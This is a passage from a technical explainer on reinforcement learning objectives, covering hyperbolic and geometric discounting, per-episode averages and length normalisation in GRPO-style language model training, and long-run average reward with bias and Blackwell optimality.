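Other weights can give the agent a reason to change its plan as time passes. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward after a delay of d steps has the weight 1/(1 + κd), where κ is a positive constant. Psychologists and economists use this formula to describe a common pattern in human choices. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example that many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later would rather have $100 today than $110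 tomorrow.

With κ = 1 and one step per day, the distant $110 is worth 3.44 and the distant $100 is worth 3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. When the $100 becomes available, it is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) points out that the factor for one extra step rises from 1/2 with no delay to 10/11 after a delay of nine steps. The preference therefore reverses when the $100 is nine days away. Under geometric discounting the factor is always γ, so the agent either prefers the $110 at every distance or never does.

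Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if, at each later step, its weights for the remaining steps are a constant multiple of its original ones. If the ratio between the weights of two steps changes, there is always a pair of rewards, one at each step, whose ranking reverses. If the weights also depend only on the delay, each must be the same fraction of the one before, which is geometric discounting. Strotz had shown this for continuous time in 1955.

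The agent at the end of the last section, which always plans for only the current step and the next, breaks the condition. It gives step 3 a weight of 0 at step 1 but a weight of 1 at step 2, so it delays its reward forever. A fixed lifetime satisfies the condition because every step up to the final one always has a weight of 1.

The weights can also depend on the agent's age. Hutter describes a scheme that gives the reward at step k a weight of 1/(k(k+1)), always counting k from the agent's first step. The agent's plans stay consistent over time, and its horizon grows with age. At step 20, for example, it places half its remaining weight on the next 20 steps.

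Uncertainty about how likely a run is to continue leads to similar weights. Suppose the chance of continuing after each step is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The average weight falls by 30% over the first step of delay but by only about 10% between the tenth and the eleventh, since a run that has lasted ten steps almost certainly has the higher chance. Tannira and Bettencourt obtain the hyperbolic formula by averaging the same way over a continuous range of risks that the run will end.

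Such an agent does not reverse its plans if it revises its estimate of the risk as it survives, because its new weights stay in proportion to the old ones. It reverses them only if it goes back to the original weights at every step.

Moghimi and colleagues tested how much consistency helps training. Under hyperbolic discounting, the policy that is best from the start may have to act differently in the same state at different times. An earlier method for hyperbolic discounting, by Fedus and colleagues in 2019, used a policy that ignores how much time has passed. Moghimi and colleagues let the policy depend on time, and in a small test it reached high scores faster than the earlier method. They also report better scores in Atari video games.

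Economists justify geometric discounting partly by its consistency. According to the survey for economists, Tjalling Koopmans derived the rule in 1960 from two assumptions: people prefer earlier rewards to equal later ones, and their preferences depend on relative delays rather than calendar dates. Economists treat the discount factor, γ, as a fact about the person, while engineers often treat it as a setting to tune.

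### The best γ in a foraging task

Samiei and colleagues tuned γ in a series of grid tasks. In the main one, the agent had to collect 40 rewards of 1 from two clusters at opposite ends of a grid. The researchers varied how widely the rewards were scattered around each cluster's centre, from a standard deviation of 1 cell to 10. They trained agents with ten discount factors between 0.5 and 1, spaced so that each effective horizon was about twice the one before. They then compared the agents on total reward and reward per step, both undiscounted and averaged over ten runs.

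The best γ was 0.938 (a horizon of 16 steps) when the standard deviation was between 1 and 5, and 0.969 (32 steps) when it was between 6 and 10. Reducing the number of rewards per cluster from 20 to 2 also favoured a higher γ, especially when the rewards were widely scattered. When rewards are far apart, an agent with a short horizon gives the next one almost no weight, so it has little incentive to move towards it.

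The values 0.938 and 0.969 are adjacent on a coarse scale, but the best γ also varied between tasks. In a second task, the agent had to reach a goal worth 40 and avoid lava cells that each carried a penalty of 0.1. Horizons from 32 to 512 steps worked best. In a third task, a reward of 36 disappeared after a time limit and smaller rewards were spread over four rooms. A horizon of 128 steps worked best there.

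The researchers trained these agents on the discounted sum of rewards but judged them by the total reward. The two scores are the same when γ = 1, yet that was not the best setting in the foraging task. This may be because an undiscounted agent has no incentive to collect rewards early as long as it gets them all before the step limit, or because learning is harder with a long horizon. In the comparison of the three tasks, the agent's state also consisted only of its position and direction, so it had no record of which rewards it had taken. The best γ in these experiments therefore depends on the learning method as well as on the distance between rewards.

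## The per-episode average and dividing by length

Under the per-episode average, each step affects the score in two ways: through its own reward, and by making the episode longer.

### Adding a constant to every step

If a designer adds a constant c to every step reward, the sum of an episode of T steps grows by cT, and dividing by T leaves c:

(r₁ + … + r_T + cT) / T = (r₁ + … + r_T) / T + c

Adding a constant c to every reward changes each episode's average by c, whatever the episode's length, so it never changes the ranking of episodes or policies. On the grid with the trapdoor, the averages are 3.33 for Direct, 2.13 for Slow, 1 for Stay and 0 for Trapdoor. With c = −6 they become −2.67, −3.87, −5 and −6, in the same order. Under the undiscounted sum, the same change made it best to fail at once.

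The average also removes the incentive behind the survival bias in imitation learning. A constant reward of +0.69 per step led Jena and colleagues' agents to continue until the time limit. Under the per-episode average, every episode would have scored 0.69, so the agents would have gained nothing by prolonging an episode.

The constant has to apply to every step. A bonus of 10 given once per episode adds 1 to the average of a ten-step episode but only 0.1 to that of a hundred-step episode, so it can change the ranking. Adding zeros after the end of an episode can also change its average, because it makes the episode longer without changing the sum. If we pad every episode on the grid to 50 steps and divide by 50, Stay scores 1, Slow 0.34 and Direct 0.2. Dividing by each episode's own length can change the order given by the undiscounted sum, but here the order stays the same because every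 sum is divided by the same number.

### When another step helps

Suppose the average after n steps is A and the next step gives a reward of r. The new average is

(nA + r) / (n + 1) = A + (r − A) / (n + 1)

An extra step raises the average only if its reward r is greater than A, the average so far. Whether r is positive makes no difference.

Suppose an agent receives rewards of 5, 3, 3 and 3 in that order and can stop after any step. Its average reward is 5 after one step, 4 after two, 3.67 after three and 3.5 after four. An agent maximizing the average should therefore stop after one step, even though each further step adds a reward of 3. The undiscounted sum rises from 5 to 14, so an agent maximizing that sum should continue to the end. The same is true for the discounted sum with any γ above 0.

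If the 5 comes last, the averages are 3, 3, 3 and 3.5, and the agent should take all four steps. The four rewards average 3.5 in either order, but the order determines what average the agent gets if it stops early.

Applying the rule requires looking more than one step ahead. In the reward sequence 5, 3, 3, 12, the second and third steps lower the average to 3.67, but the fourth raises it to 5.75. The last three rewards average 6, which is more than the first reward of 5. In general, continuing is worthwhile if some stretch of steps, starting with the next one, has a higher average reward than the episode so far.

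When the average is negative, steps with zero reward raise it. An agent that receives −10 on its first step and 0 from then on has an average of −10 after one step, −5 after two and −0.1 after a hundred, so it does best to make the episode as long as possible. If the first reward is 10 instead, each later step lowers the average, and the agent does best to stop after the first step.

### Why the average is hard to plan with

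Under the average, the rewards an agent has already received can affect what it should do next, whereas under the undiscounted sum they do not. Suppose two agents stand in the same cell after one step, and each can stop or take one more step for a reward of 3. The first agent received 5 on its first step, so continuing lowers its average from 5 to 4. The second received 1, so continuing raises its average from 1 to 2.

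A policy that depends only on the cell can't be right for both agents. The state also has to include the running sum and the number of steps, the same two numbers that Tang and colleagues used to calculate the average recursively. An agent that ignores its past rewards and steps may abandon its plan. With the rewards 1, 5 and 4, the averages from the start are 1, 3 and 3.33, so the best plan is to take all three steps. If the agent starts a new average at the second step, the averages are 5 and then 4.5, so it stops before the last reward.

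The worth of a reward also depends on how long the episode turns out to be, which the agent may not know yet.

This complicates learning as well as planning. Many algorithms adjust a policy by making each action more or less likely in proportion to the credit it receives. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that when rewards are summed, an action's credit can leave out all the rewards that came before it. Those rewards are already fixed when the agent acts, so including them adds noise to the adjustment without changing its average.

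Under the per-episode average, past rewards are fixed, but each extra step increases the number they are divided by. In the earlier example, the agent has received 5 and can take another step for 3. The new reward contributes 3/2 = 1.5 to the average, but the extra step also cuts the contribution of the 5 from 5 to 2.5, so the average falls by 1. An algorithm that ignored past rewards would count only the 1.5 and encourage the agent to continue.

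### Averaging the update instead of the reward

Language model training often divides by length, but it usually divides the training update rather than the reward. Dividing the update has a different effect from dividing the reward.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, the state is the question plus the text so far, and a complete answer is an episode. On mathematics problems, a program typically checks the final result and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The undiscounted sum of rewards is then 1 or 0, however long the answer is.

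*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. The program scores each answer.
3. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
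4. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If two answers out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The comparison within the group replaces the separate value model that an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses to estimate expected scores.

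Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, including tokens that had nothing to do with the result. GRPO computes the loss, the single number used for training, by averaging over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers. A penalty of 1 therefore becomes 0.01 per token in a 100-token answer and 0.001 per token in a 1,000-token answer. A positive advantage shrinks in the same way.

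Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by length makes training reinforce the tokens of right answers more strongly when the answer is short, and discourage the tokens of wrong answers less when the answer is long.

It may seem that this should make no difference, because the tokens of each answer still add up to the same total. But a single early token can commit the model to a long or a short answer, and the strength of the push on that token depends on the length that follows. Suppose the first token determines which of three answers the model gives, and each is equally likely. One is right and two are wrong, so the average reward is 1/3. (The standard deviation would scale all three pushes equally, so the table leaves it out.)

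| Answer | Tokens | Reward minus average | Divided by length | Compared with the mean push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,000 | +0.667 | +0.00067 | +0.00167 |
| Short, wrong | 100 | −0.333 | −0.00333 | −0.00233 |
| Long, wrong | 1,000 | −0.333 | −0.00033 | **+0.00067** |

The three probabilities must add up to 1, so an answer becomes more likely if its push is above the mean of the three, which is −0.001. The long wrong answer is above the mean, so training makes it more likely even though its advantage is negative. Without the division by length, both wrong answers would become less likely by the same amount.

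Averaging the reward itself would not favor longer wrong answers, because the right answer would score 1/1,000 and both wrong answers would score 0 whatever their length. GRPO subtracts the group's average before it divides by length, so a wrong answer starts with a negative number that moves closer to zero as the answer gets longer, as it did for the agent that lost 10 on its first step. Subtracting a constant from every step doesn't change how the per-episode average ranks episodes, but GRPO subtracts its constant once per answer, so dividing by length shrinks that constant more for longer answers.

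### Changing the divisor

Liu, Chen and colleagues derived the update that follows from maximising the expected reward. It weights each token by the advantage of its answer and does not divide by the answer's length. Their algorithm, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides the sum over each answer's tokens by the same constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. It also drops the division by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

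They found the same division by answer length in the PPO code of five popular open-source packages, although the PPO formula does not include it. They suggest that programmers carried it over from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. The division is harmless there because every sequence has the same length.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead, so every token counts equally apart from its advantage. The developers said they made the change because, under GRPO, the model learned too little from good long answers and training did not sufficiently penalise long answers full of gibberish and repetition.

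Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Balanced Aggregation* that dividing by the total number of tokens introduces a different bias. Suppose a group has two right answers of 100 tokens each and two wrong ones of 300 each, with advantages of +1 and −1. The update then encourages 200 tokens and discourages 600. Their alternative averages over the tokens in right answers and the tokens in wrong answers separately, then weights each average by the number of answers of that kind.

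According to the derivation by Liu, Chen and colleagues, the imbalance between 200 and 600 is not an error, because a longer answer contains more choices to correct. The two groups therefore disagree about what makes an update unbiased. Even if Dr. GRPO follows the expected reward more closely, another rule may train more stably on a limited number of answers.

*VL Norm* (2025) compromises between Dr. GRPO and GRPO by dividing by a constant and weighting each answer by its length to the power −α. With α = 0 all tokens count equally, and with α = 1 the relative weights are the same as in GRPO.

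The choice is harder for agents that use tools over many turns, because their runs vary widely in length. *EviRover* (2026) argues for averaging within each run first, since a few very long runs otherwise dominate the update. The software in *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) may split one run into several training samples, sometimes for incidental reasons. The paper prefers to average over all the tokens of a run, so that the number of samples does not affect the run's weight.

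### GSPO and the length-unbiased version

Training usually makes several updates with each batch of answers to get more out of it. During these updates, the model drifts away from the version that wrote the answers. GRPO therefore divides each token's probability under the current model by its probability under the older version. If this ratio moves too far from 1, the token stops contributing to the update, which is called clipping.

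*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced GSPO, an algorithm that replaces an answer's token ratios with their geometric mean and clips whole answers at a time. This makes training more stable for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The Qwen team (2025), which developed GSPO, credits it with improvements in its Qwen3 models.

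The geometric mean brings back the division by length, because its logarithm is the average of the tokens' log-ratios. Each token's share of the update is again 1 divided by the length of the answer. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that the division does more harm in GSPO than in GRPO. GSPO clips many more tokens, and its usual settings let an answer's probability rise further than it can fall, so it clips more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers then dominate the update, and among them the division favours short ones.

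Under otherwise identical settings, training the same image-and-text model with GRPO made its answers grow longer, while training it with GSPO made them grow shorter. Adding harder mathematics problems to the training data made answers grow longer with GSPO too.

Their algorithm, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's loss by the answer's length, which cancels the division. They compared it with GSPO on a 7-billion-parameter model and a larger mixture-of-experts model. The AIME scores in the table are percentages of problems solved from a competition for strong secondary-school students.

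| Model | Algorithm | Mean answer length (tokens) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6 | 76.3 |

With LUSPO, answers were about 1.5 times as long as with GSPO for the first model and 1.6 times as long for the second. The largest gain in score was 17 points, on AIME 2025. These comparisons don't include GRPO. The researchers did run all three algorithms on six tests with images, where the average scores were 44.0 for GRPO, 43.6 for GSPO and 45.6 for LUSPO. GRPO also divides by length, but it was only 1.6 points behind LUSPO and beat it on two of the six tests.

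LUSPO uses the same ratio as GSPO, so one effect of length remains. *ReSPO* (2026) points out that the geometric mean gives two answers the same ratio if their average change per token is the same, even if one is much longer. Suppose the logarithm of each token's probability has risen by 0.01. An answer of 100 tokens has become 2.7 times as likely and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 22,000 times as likely, but the ratio is 1.01 for both.

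The table shows how much each rule weights a token in a 100-token answer relative to a token in a 1,000-token answer, when both answers are in the same group and have the same advantage. The comparison leaves out clipping.

| Rule | Divides each answer by | Relative weight of a token in the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | its own length | 10 |
| GSPO | its own length | 10 |
| Dr. GRPO | a constant | 1 |
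| DAPO | the group's total tokens | 1 |
| LUSPO | nothing | 1 |

### How large the bias is in practice

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, produced steadily longer answers during training. Many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that dividing by length may also have contributed to the increase.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" compares GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with each. Answers grew longer at first with both methods, as the rewards rose. When the rewards began to level off, answers kept growing with GRPO but stopped growing with Dr. GRPO. On test problems, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was similar. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters showed the same difference in length. Dr. GRPO also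 removes the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, trained a model of the same size on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. With GRPO, wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer, while right answers lengthened only slightly. When the researchers trained on right answers alone, right and wrong answers stayed about equally long, but accuracy was 54% instead of 71%. The change in lengths fits the explanation that long wrong answers are penalized too little, but leaving out wrong answers is a much bigger change than altering the divisor.

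Liu, Yin and colleagues consider the effect in GRPO "not very significant", because encouragement and discouragement roughly balance. If answers of every length are right equally often, for instance, the average advantage at each length is zero, and dividing by the length leaves it at zero. In the example with three answers, the short answer was always wrong and half of the long ones were right, so encouragement and discouragement did not balance.

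The effect on accuracy has been small in several direct tests. *DAPO* added its changes to GRPO one at a time, which raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 from 30% to 50%. Dividing by the total number of tokens accounted for one point, from 41% to 42%. *DAPO* kept this change because training was more stable and answers lengthened more steadily. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) also reports slightly better results and fewer sudden jumps in the loss with this divisor.

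Huang and colleagues tested three rules on two models and two sets of training problems, keeping everything else the same. The table shows the average accuracy on six tests, first at its peak during training and then at the end.

| Model and training problems | Per answer (GRPO) | All tokens (DAPO) | Right and wrong separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8, then 34.5 | 36.0, then 33.6 | 36.3, then 34.2 |
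| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1, then 31.7 | 35.4, then 32.9 | 34.2, then 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5, then 44.8 | 48.8, then 43.6 | 49.3, then 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1, then 46.1 | 48.4, then 43.5 | 48.8, then 46.4 |

The best and worst peaks in each row differ by less than 1.4 points. The differences at the end of training are larger, up to 3.4 points, and dividing by all tokens did worst in three of the four rows. Huang and colleagues attribute the pattern to answer length. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers varied widely in length, which makes GRPO's weights very uneven. Qwen3-1.7B's answers varied less, but its wrong answers were much longer than its right ones, which creates the imbalance that Huang and colleagues object to in DAPO.

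The starting model matters in other experiments too. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training techniques, found that dividing by all tokens worked better for the base version of Qwen3-8B, which had only been pretrained, while averaging per answer worked better for the version trained to follow instructions.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, measured how much the lengths of answers to the same question varied by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. This ratio was 1.10 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 0.45 for a model that had already learned to write long solutions from a stronger one. With GRPO, the first model's wrong answers became much longer than its right ones and its training was unstable. The second model trained stably with the same division by length.

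A rule that produces longer answers may raise or lower accuracy. Liu, Yin and colleagues regard faster growth in length as a sign of greater ability, while Liu, Chen and colleagues count the tokens saved as a benefit. Nohara and colleagues deliberately varied answer length, mostly with explicit penalties in the reward, and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens and 19.5% with answers of over 12,000. On AIME 2025, the hardest of their four mathematics tests, the same model's accuracy rose with length over the whole range they tried, from 13.3% to 21.5%.

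## The long-run average and its dispute with discounting

The per-episode average is defined only for episodes that end. For a task that never ends, a designer can use the long-run average instead. No finite stretch of reward or penalty affects this average, however large or long, because the run continues forever.

### What the long-run average leaves out

Suppose an agent receives nothing for a million steps and then 2 on every step. After n steps its average is 2 − 2,000,000/n, which is 1 after two million steps, 1.998 after a billion, and 2 in the limit. An agent that earns 2 from the first step has the same long-run average, so the two rank equally. They would still tie if the first agent lost 1,000 on each of its first million steps.

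The long-run average also gives an agent no reason to hurry. Imagine a machine that gives a reward of 1 per step forever once the agent switches it on. The long-run average is 1 no matter when the agent switches it on, and 0 if it never does. A policy that switches it on with a probability of one in a million at each step waits about a million steps on average, but its long-run average is still the best possible. Hutter says of agents that put off reward like this that "immortal agents are lazy". Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, call the long-run average "often too asymptotic".

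### Gain, bias and Blackwell optimality

Researchers also call the long-run average of a policy its gain. The bias is the extra reward that the agent collects on the way, compared with earning the gain on every step. With g for the gain and r₁, r₂, … for the expected step rewards, it is

(r₁ − g) + (r₂ − g) + (r₃ − g) + …

After a large number n of steps, the total reward is therefore close to gn plus the bias. If the running total of the differences keeps oscillating, the bias is its long-run average. Schneckenreither compares two loops, one with rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the other with rewards 0, 2, 0, 2, …. Both have a gain of 1. The running total alternates between 1 and 0 for the first and between −1 and 0 for the second, so their biases are 0.5 and −0.5.

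The table shows five policies that each lead to a steady reward.

| Policy | Step rewards | Gain | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall | 100, then 1.9 for ever | 1.9 | 98.1 |
| Idle | 0 for a million steps, then 2 for ever | 2 | −2,000,000 |
| Plain | 0, then 2 for ever | 2 | −2 |
| Late bonus | 0, 3, then 2 for ever | 2 | −1 |
| Early bonus | 3, 0, then 2 for ever | 2 | −1 |

A gain-optimal policy has the highest gain, which rules out only Windfall. A bias-optimal policy has the highest bias among the gain-optimal ones, which rules out Idle and Plain. Windfall has the highest bias of all, but bias only breaks ties in gain. Its total reward is higher than Early bonus's for the first 990 steps, equal at step 991 and lower after that.

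The two bonus policies tie on both measures. Blackwell optimality, which requires a policy to be best under the discounted sum for every γ close enough to 1, breaks this tie too. The bonus is worth 3 under Early bonus and 3γ under Late bonus, so Early bonus is the better policy for every γ below 1.

A formula connects the three criteria. The discounted sum of an unending run equals

g/(1−γ) + bias + remainder

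where the remainder shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. For Early bonus at γ = 0.99, this gives 200 − 1 + 0.02 = 199.02. When γ is close enough to 1, the first term outweighs everything else, so the gain decides. If the gains are equal, the bias decides, and if the biases are equal too, the remainder does. According to Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Veinott split the remainder into a series of further tie-breakers in 1969. In a task with finitely many states, a finite number of them is enough to reach Blackwell optimality.

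Every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell-optimal policy. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) explains that the range of discount factors splits into finitely many segments, each with its own best policy. The grid in the earlier sections has several such segments. The Blackwell-optimal policy is the best one in the last segment, which runs up to 1.

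If a task ends and every reward after that is 0, all policies that finish have a gain of 0, so gain can't rank them. The bias of each is then its undiscounted sum of rewards. Blackwell optimality maximises that sum and breaks ties by the timing of the rewards. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Blackwell optimality to select, from the policies that succeed most often, the policies that give the shortest answers.

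Ties in gain also occur in realistic problems. Schneckenreither analysed a server with a queue, where the agent receives a reward for each job it accepts and a penalty that rises with the queue's length. In one setting, admitting up to two jobs and admitting up to three both had a gain of 30. Only the second was bias-optimal, because the reward for the extra job exceeded the penalty it added.

Dewanto and Gallagher state that gain needs no tie-breaker if every policy keeps returning to every state. A small example contradicts this. Suppose an agent alternates between working and reloading, and reloading takes one step and gives no reward. Each step of fast work gives a reward of 2 and always leads to reloading. Each step of slow work gives 1.5 and leads to reloading half the time and to more work otherwise. The fast policy collects 2 every two steps and the slow one collects an average of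 3 every three steps, so both have a gain of 1, and both keep returning to both states. Starting from work, though, the fast policy has a bias of 1/2 and the slow one 1/3. The fast policy also has the higher discounted sum for every γ below 1.

### The argument that discounting is not an optimisation problem

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that researchers should use the long-run average for unending tasks. Their argument against discounting has four steps:

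1. The usual definition calls a policy optimal if, from every state, its discounted sum is at least as high as that of any other policy.
2. Such a policy exists if the agent can choose its action in each state separately.
3. Large tasks have too many states for that. The agent has to generalise, for example with a neural network, so changing its behaviour in one state also changes it in others. It usually can't represent the policy that is best everywhere.
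4. Among the policies it can represent, one is often better from some states and worse from others. The definition then doesn't single out a best policy.

As an example of the last step, suppose an agent alternates between rooms X and Y, switching rooms and pressing one button at each time step. The red button gives a reward of 3 in room X and 0 in room Y. The blue button gives 0 in room X and 2 in room Y. The agent can't tell the rooms apart, so it has to press the same button in both. The discounted sums below use γ = 0.5.

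| Policy | Discounted sum from X | Discounted sum from Y | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | **4** | 2 | **1.5** |
| Blue | 1.33 | **2.67** | 1 |

The red policy is better from room X and the blue policy from room Y, so neither is optimal by the usual definition. Each policy has a single long-run average, whichever room the agent starts in, and red's is higher.

A designer could also get one number from the discounted sums by averaging them over the states, but would have to choose how much weight each state gets. Naik and colleagues consider several choices. They reject the obvious one, weighting each state by the probability of starting there, because it gives too much importance to the beginning of a run that never ends, and the agent may never return to its starting states.

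Another choice is to weight each state by the share of time the agent spends there in the long run. This makes the discount factor irrelevant. If the first state comes from the long-run distribution, so does every later one, and the expected reward on every step is the gain. The weighted discounted sum is therefore

g + γg + γ²g + … = g/(1−γ)

In the example, the agent spends half its time in each room. The weighted sums are 1.5/(1−0.5) = 3 for red and 1/(1−0.5) = 2 for blue. Changing γ rescales both scores by the same factor, so it never changes their order.

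A discounting algorithm can still fail to maximise the long-run average, depending on γ. The printer and mail loops in an earlier section showed this, as does Naik and colleagues' example of a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps. The weights in the formula depend on the policy, because the policy affects how much time the agent spends in each state. Q-learning does not account for this effect, and in each state it picks the action with the highest discounted sum from there.

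### Testing the premises

The title of Naik and colleagues' paper overstates their argument. Weighting each state's value by the probability of starting there gives every policy a single score, and that is enough to define an optimisation problem. Dewanto and Gallagher give this same score as the objective of methods that adjust a policy's parameters to raise the discounted sum. Naik and colleagues reject it because they think it measures the wrong thing, which is a judgement about what the designer wants.

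In the example, if the agent always starts in room Y, blue beats red by 2.67 to 2 at γ = 0.5, because it collects its 2 on the first step. Over the long run, though, blue averages 1 per step and red averages 1.5. Red would have won if the designer had scored the policies one step later, from room X. This dependence on the starting room is a serious fault if the run is long and its opening has no special importance. A designer who cares about the opening, perhaps because early losses could end the project, has a reason to give the starting states extra weight.

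The long-run average has a similar problem when some decisions are irreversible. Suppose the agent stays forever in the room where it starts. Red averages 3 in room X and 0 in room Y, while blue averages 0 in room X and 2 in room Y. Neither is better from both rooms, so the designer needs starting probabilities here as well. Naik and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the share of time spent in each state doesn't depend on where the agent starts.

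Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, argue that irreversible decisions are common in practice. A robot that goes down a steep slope may be unable to climb back, and a risky route may permanently damage its parts. A finite loss does not change the long-run average, but a single irreversible mistake can lower it.

Giving each policy a single score doesn't guarantee a best policy either, although Naik and colleagues say it does. In Hutter's example of the agent that gains by waiting, every policy scores below 1, and for each policy, another scores higher. A guarantee needs a further condition, such as a finite number of policies.

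Raising γ can also make the same policy best from every state. In the example with two rooms, red is better from both when γ is above 2/3. More generally, suppose there are finitely many policies, none of their gains depends on the starting state, and one policy has a higher gain than all the others. That policy is then best from every state once γ is close enough to 1. A neural network can represent a practically unlimited number of policies with almost equal gains, so there may be no single γ that is high enough.

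### The case for discounting

Discounting makes early losses count. At γ = 0.9999, Early bonus, Late bonus and Plain all have discounted sums above 19,990, while Idle's is practically zero. All four have the same long-run average.

Discounting also ranks Windfall above Idle unless γ is above about 0.99999995, although Idle has the higher gain. That ranking can be sensible, because Idle takes about 20 million steps to overtake Windfall's total reward, and Windfall is the better policy for any shorter run.

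The second reply is that discounting makes learning easier. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that without discounting, updates are not guaranteed to bring candidate value functions closer together, and the basic method may never converge. Discounting also reduces random variation in estimates, and the same theory applies whether or not decisions are reversible.

In a task with finitely many states and actions, if a policy depends only on the current state, its discounted sum multiplied by (1−γ) tends to its long-run average reward, or gain, as γ approaches 1. Each such task also has a critical value of γ, above which every policy that is best from all states under the discounted sum is Blackwell-optimal, and therefore gain-optimal. A designer who sets γ above that value gets the best long-run average, and all the tie-breakers between policies with the same average, from one formula.

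The critical value of γ depends on the task, and the designer usually doesn't know it. Dewanto and Gallagher measured it at about 0.83 in one grid task, where Q-learning found worse policies with a lower γ and learned more slowly with a higher one. Naik and colleagues add that most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1. If γ is too close to 1, rounding errors can hide the tie-breakers.

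A small change in the rewards can move the critical value of γ much closer to 1. Early bonus beats Windfall when γ is above about 0.999. If Windfall's steady reward rises from 1.9 to 1.999, the critical value becomes about 0.99999. If the steady reward rises to 2, the gains are equal, and Windfall is best for every γ because of its reward of 100 on the first step.

Boone and Tuynman show that the same sensitivity limits what an agent can learn from data. In their example, one policy earns 2 per step in the long run and gets an extra reward at the start. Another earns 2 + θ per step without the extra reward, and the agent doesn't know θ. If θ is even slightly positive, the second policy has the higher gain. If θ is exactly zero, the first policy is better because it has the higher bias, but no finite amount of data can prove that θ is exactly zero.

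Their algorithm treats policies as tied if they look equally good to within a margin, which it narrows as data accumulate. The probability that it recommends a wrong policy falls to zero, even when the goal is Blackwell optimality. An algorithm can certify its answer in finite time only if exactly one policy satisfies the Bellman optimality equations for gain and bias. This condition is the same for gain, bias and Blackwell optimality, so aiming only for the best gain doesn't make certification any easier.

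### Algorithms that learn the long-run average

Discounting isn't the only way to keep learned values finite. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) describes R-learning, which Schwartz introduced in 1993. The agent keeps an estimate of its average reward and subtracts it from every step reward before updating its values. It updates each action's value towards

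step reward − estimated average + value of the best next action

On the loop that gives 2, 0, 2, 0, …, the average is 1, and values of 0.5 and −0.5 satisfy this rule, since 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. These are the biases of the loop's two states. Any other pair with the same difference, such as 10.5 and 9.5, also satisfies the rule. Adding the same constant to both values doesn't affect which action looks best, but it complicates the theory. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) notes that earlier methods for evaluating a policy could converge to different values in different runs. It proposes a method that samples from two independent copies of the process at each update, and a variant that needs only one copy.

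Yu and Heidt's algorithm can handle irreversible decisions. It needs to know which states can lead to which, but not how likely each transition is. It first splits the task into regions within which the agent can always return to any state it has left. It then learns the best long-run average in each region and whether to stay there or leave by a particular exit. The basic version reaches a gain-optimal policy after a finite time, but it can earn little on the way to its final region. In their experiments, a version that also aims for near-optimal bias consistently earned more on the way.

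Other work combines the two approaches by subtracting the average reward inside a discounting algorithm, for a reason Schneckenreither gives. In the example with the two loops, at γ = 0.99, the better action has a discounted value of 100.50 and the worse one 100.48. Almost all of each value is the term g/(1−γ), which is 100 for both, and the agent has to learn that term before it can detect the difference of 0.02.

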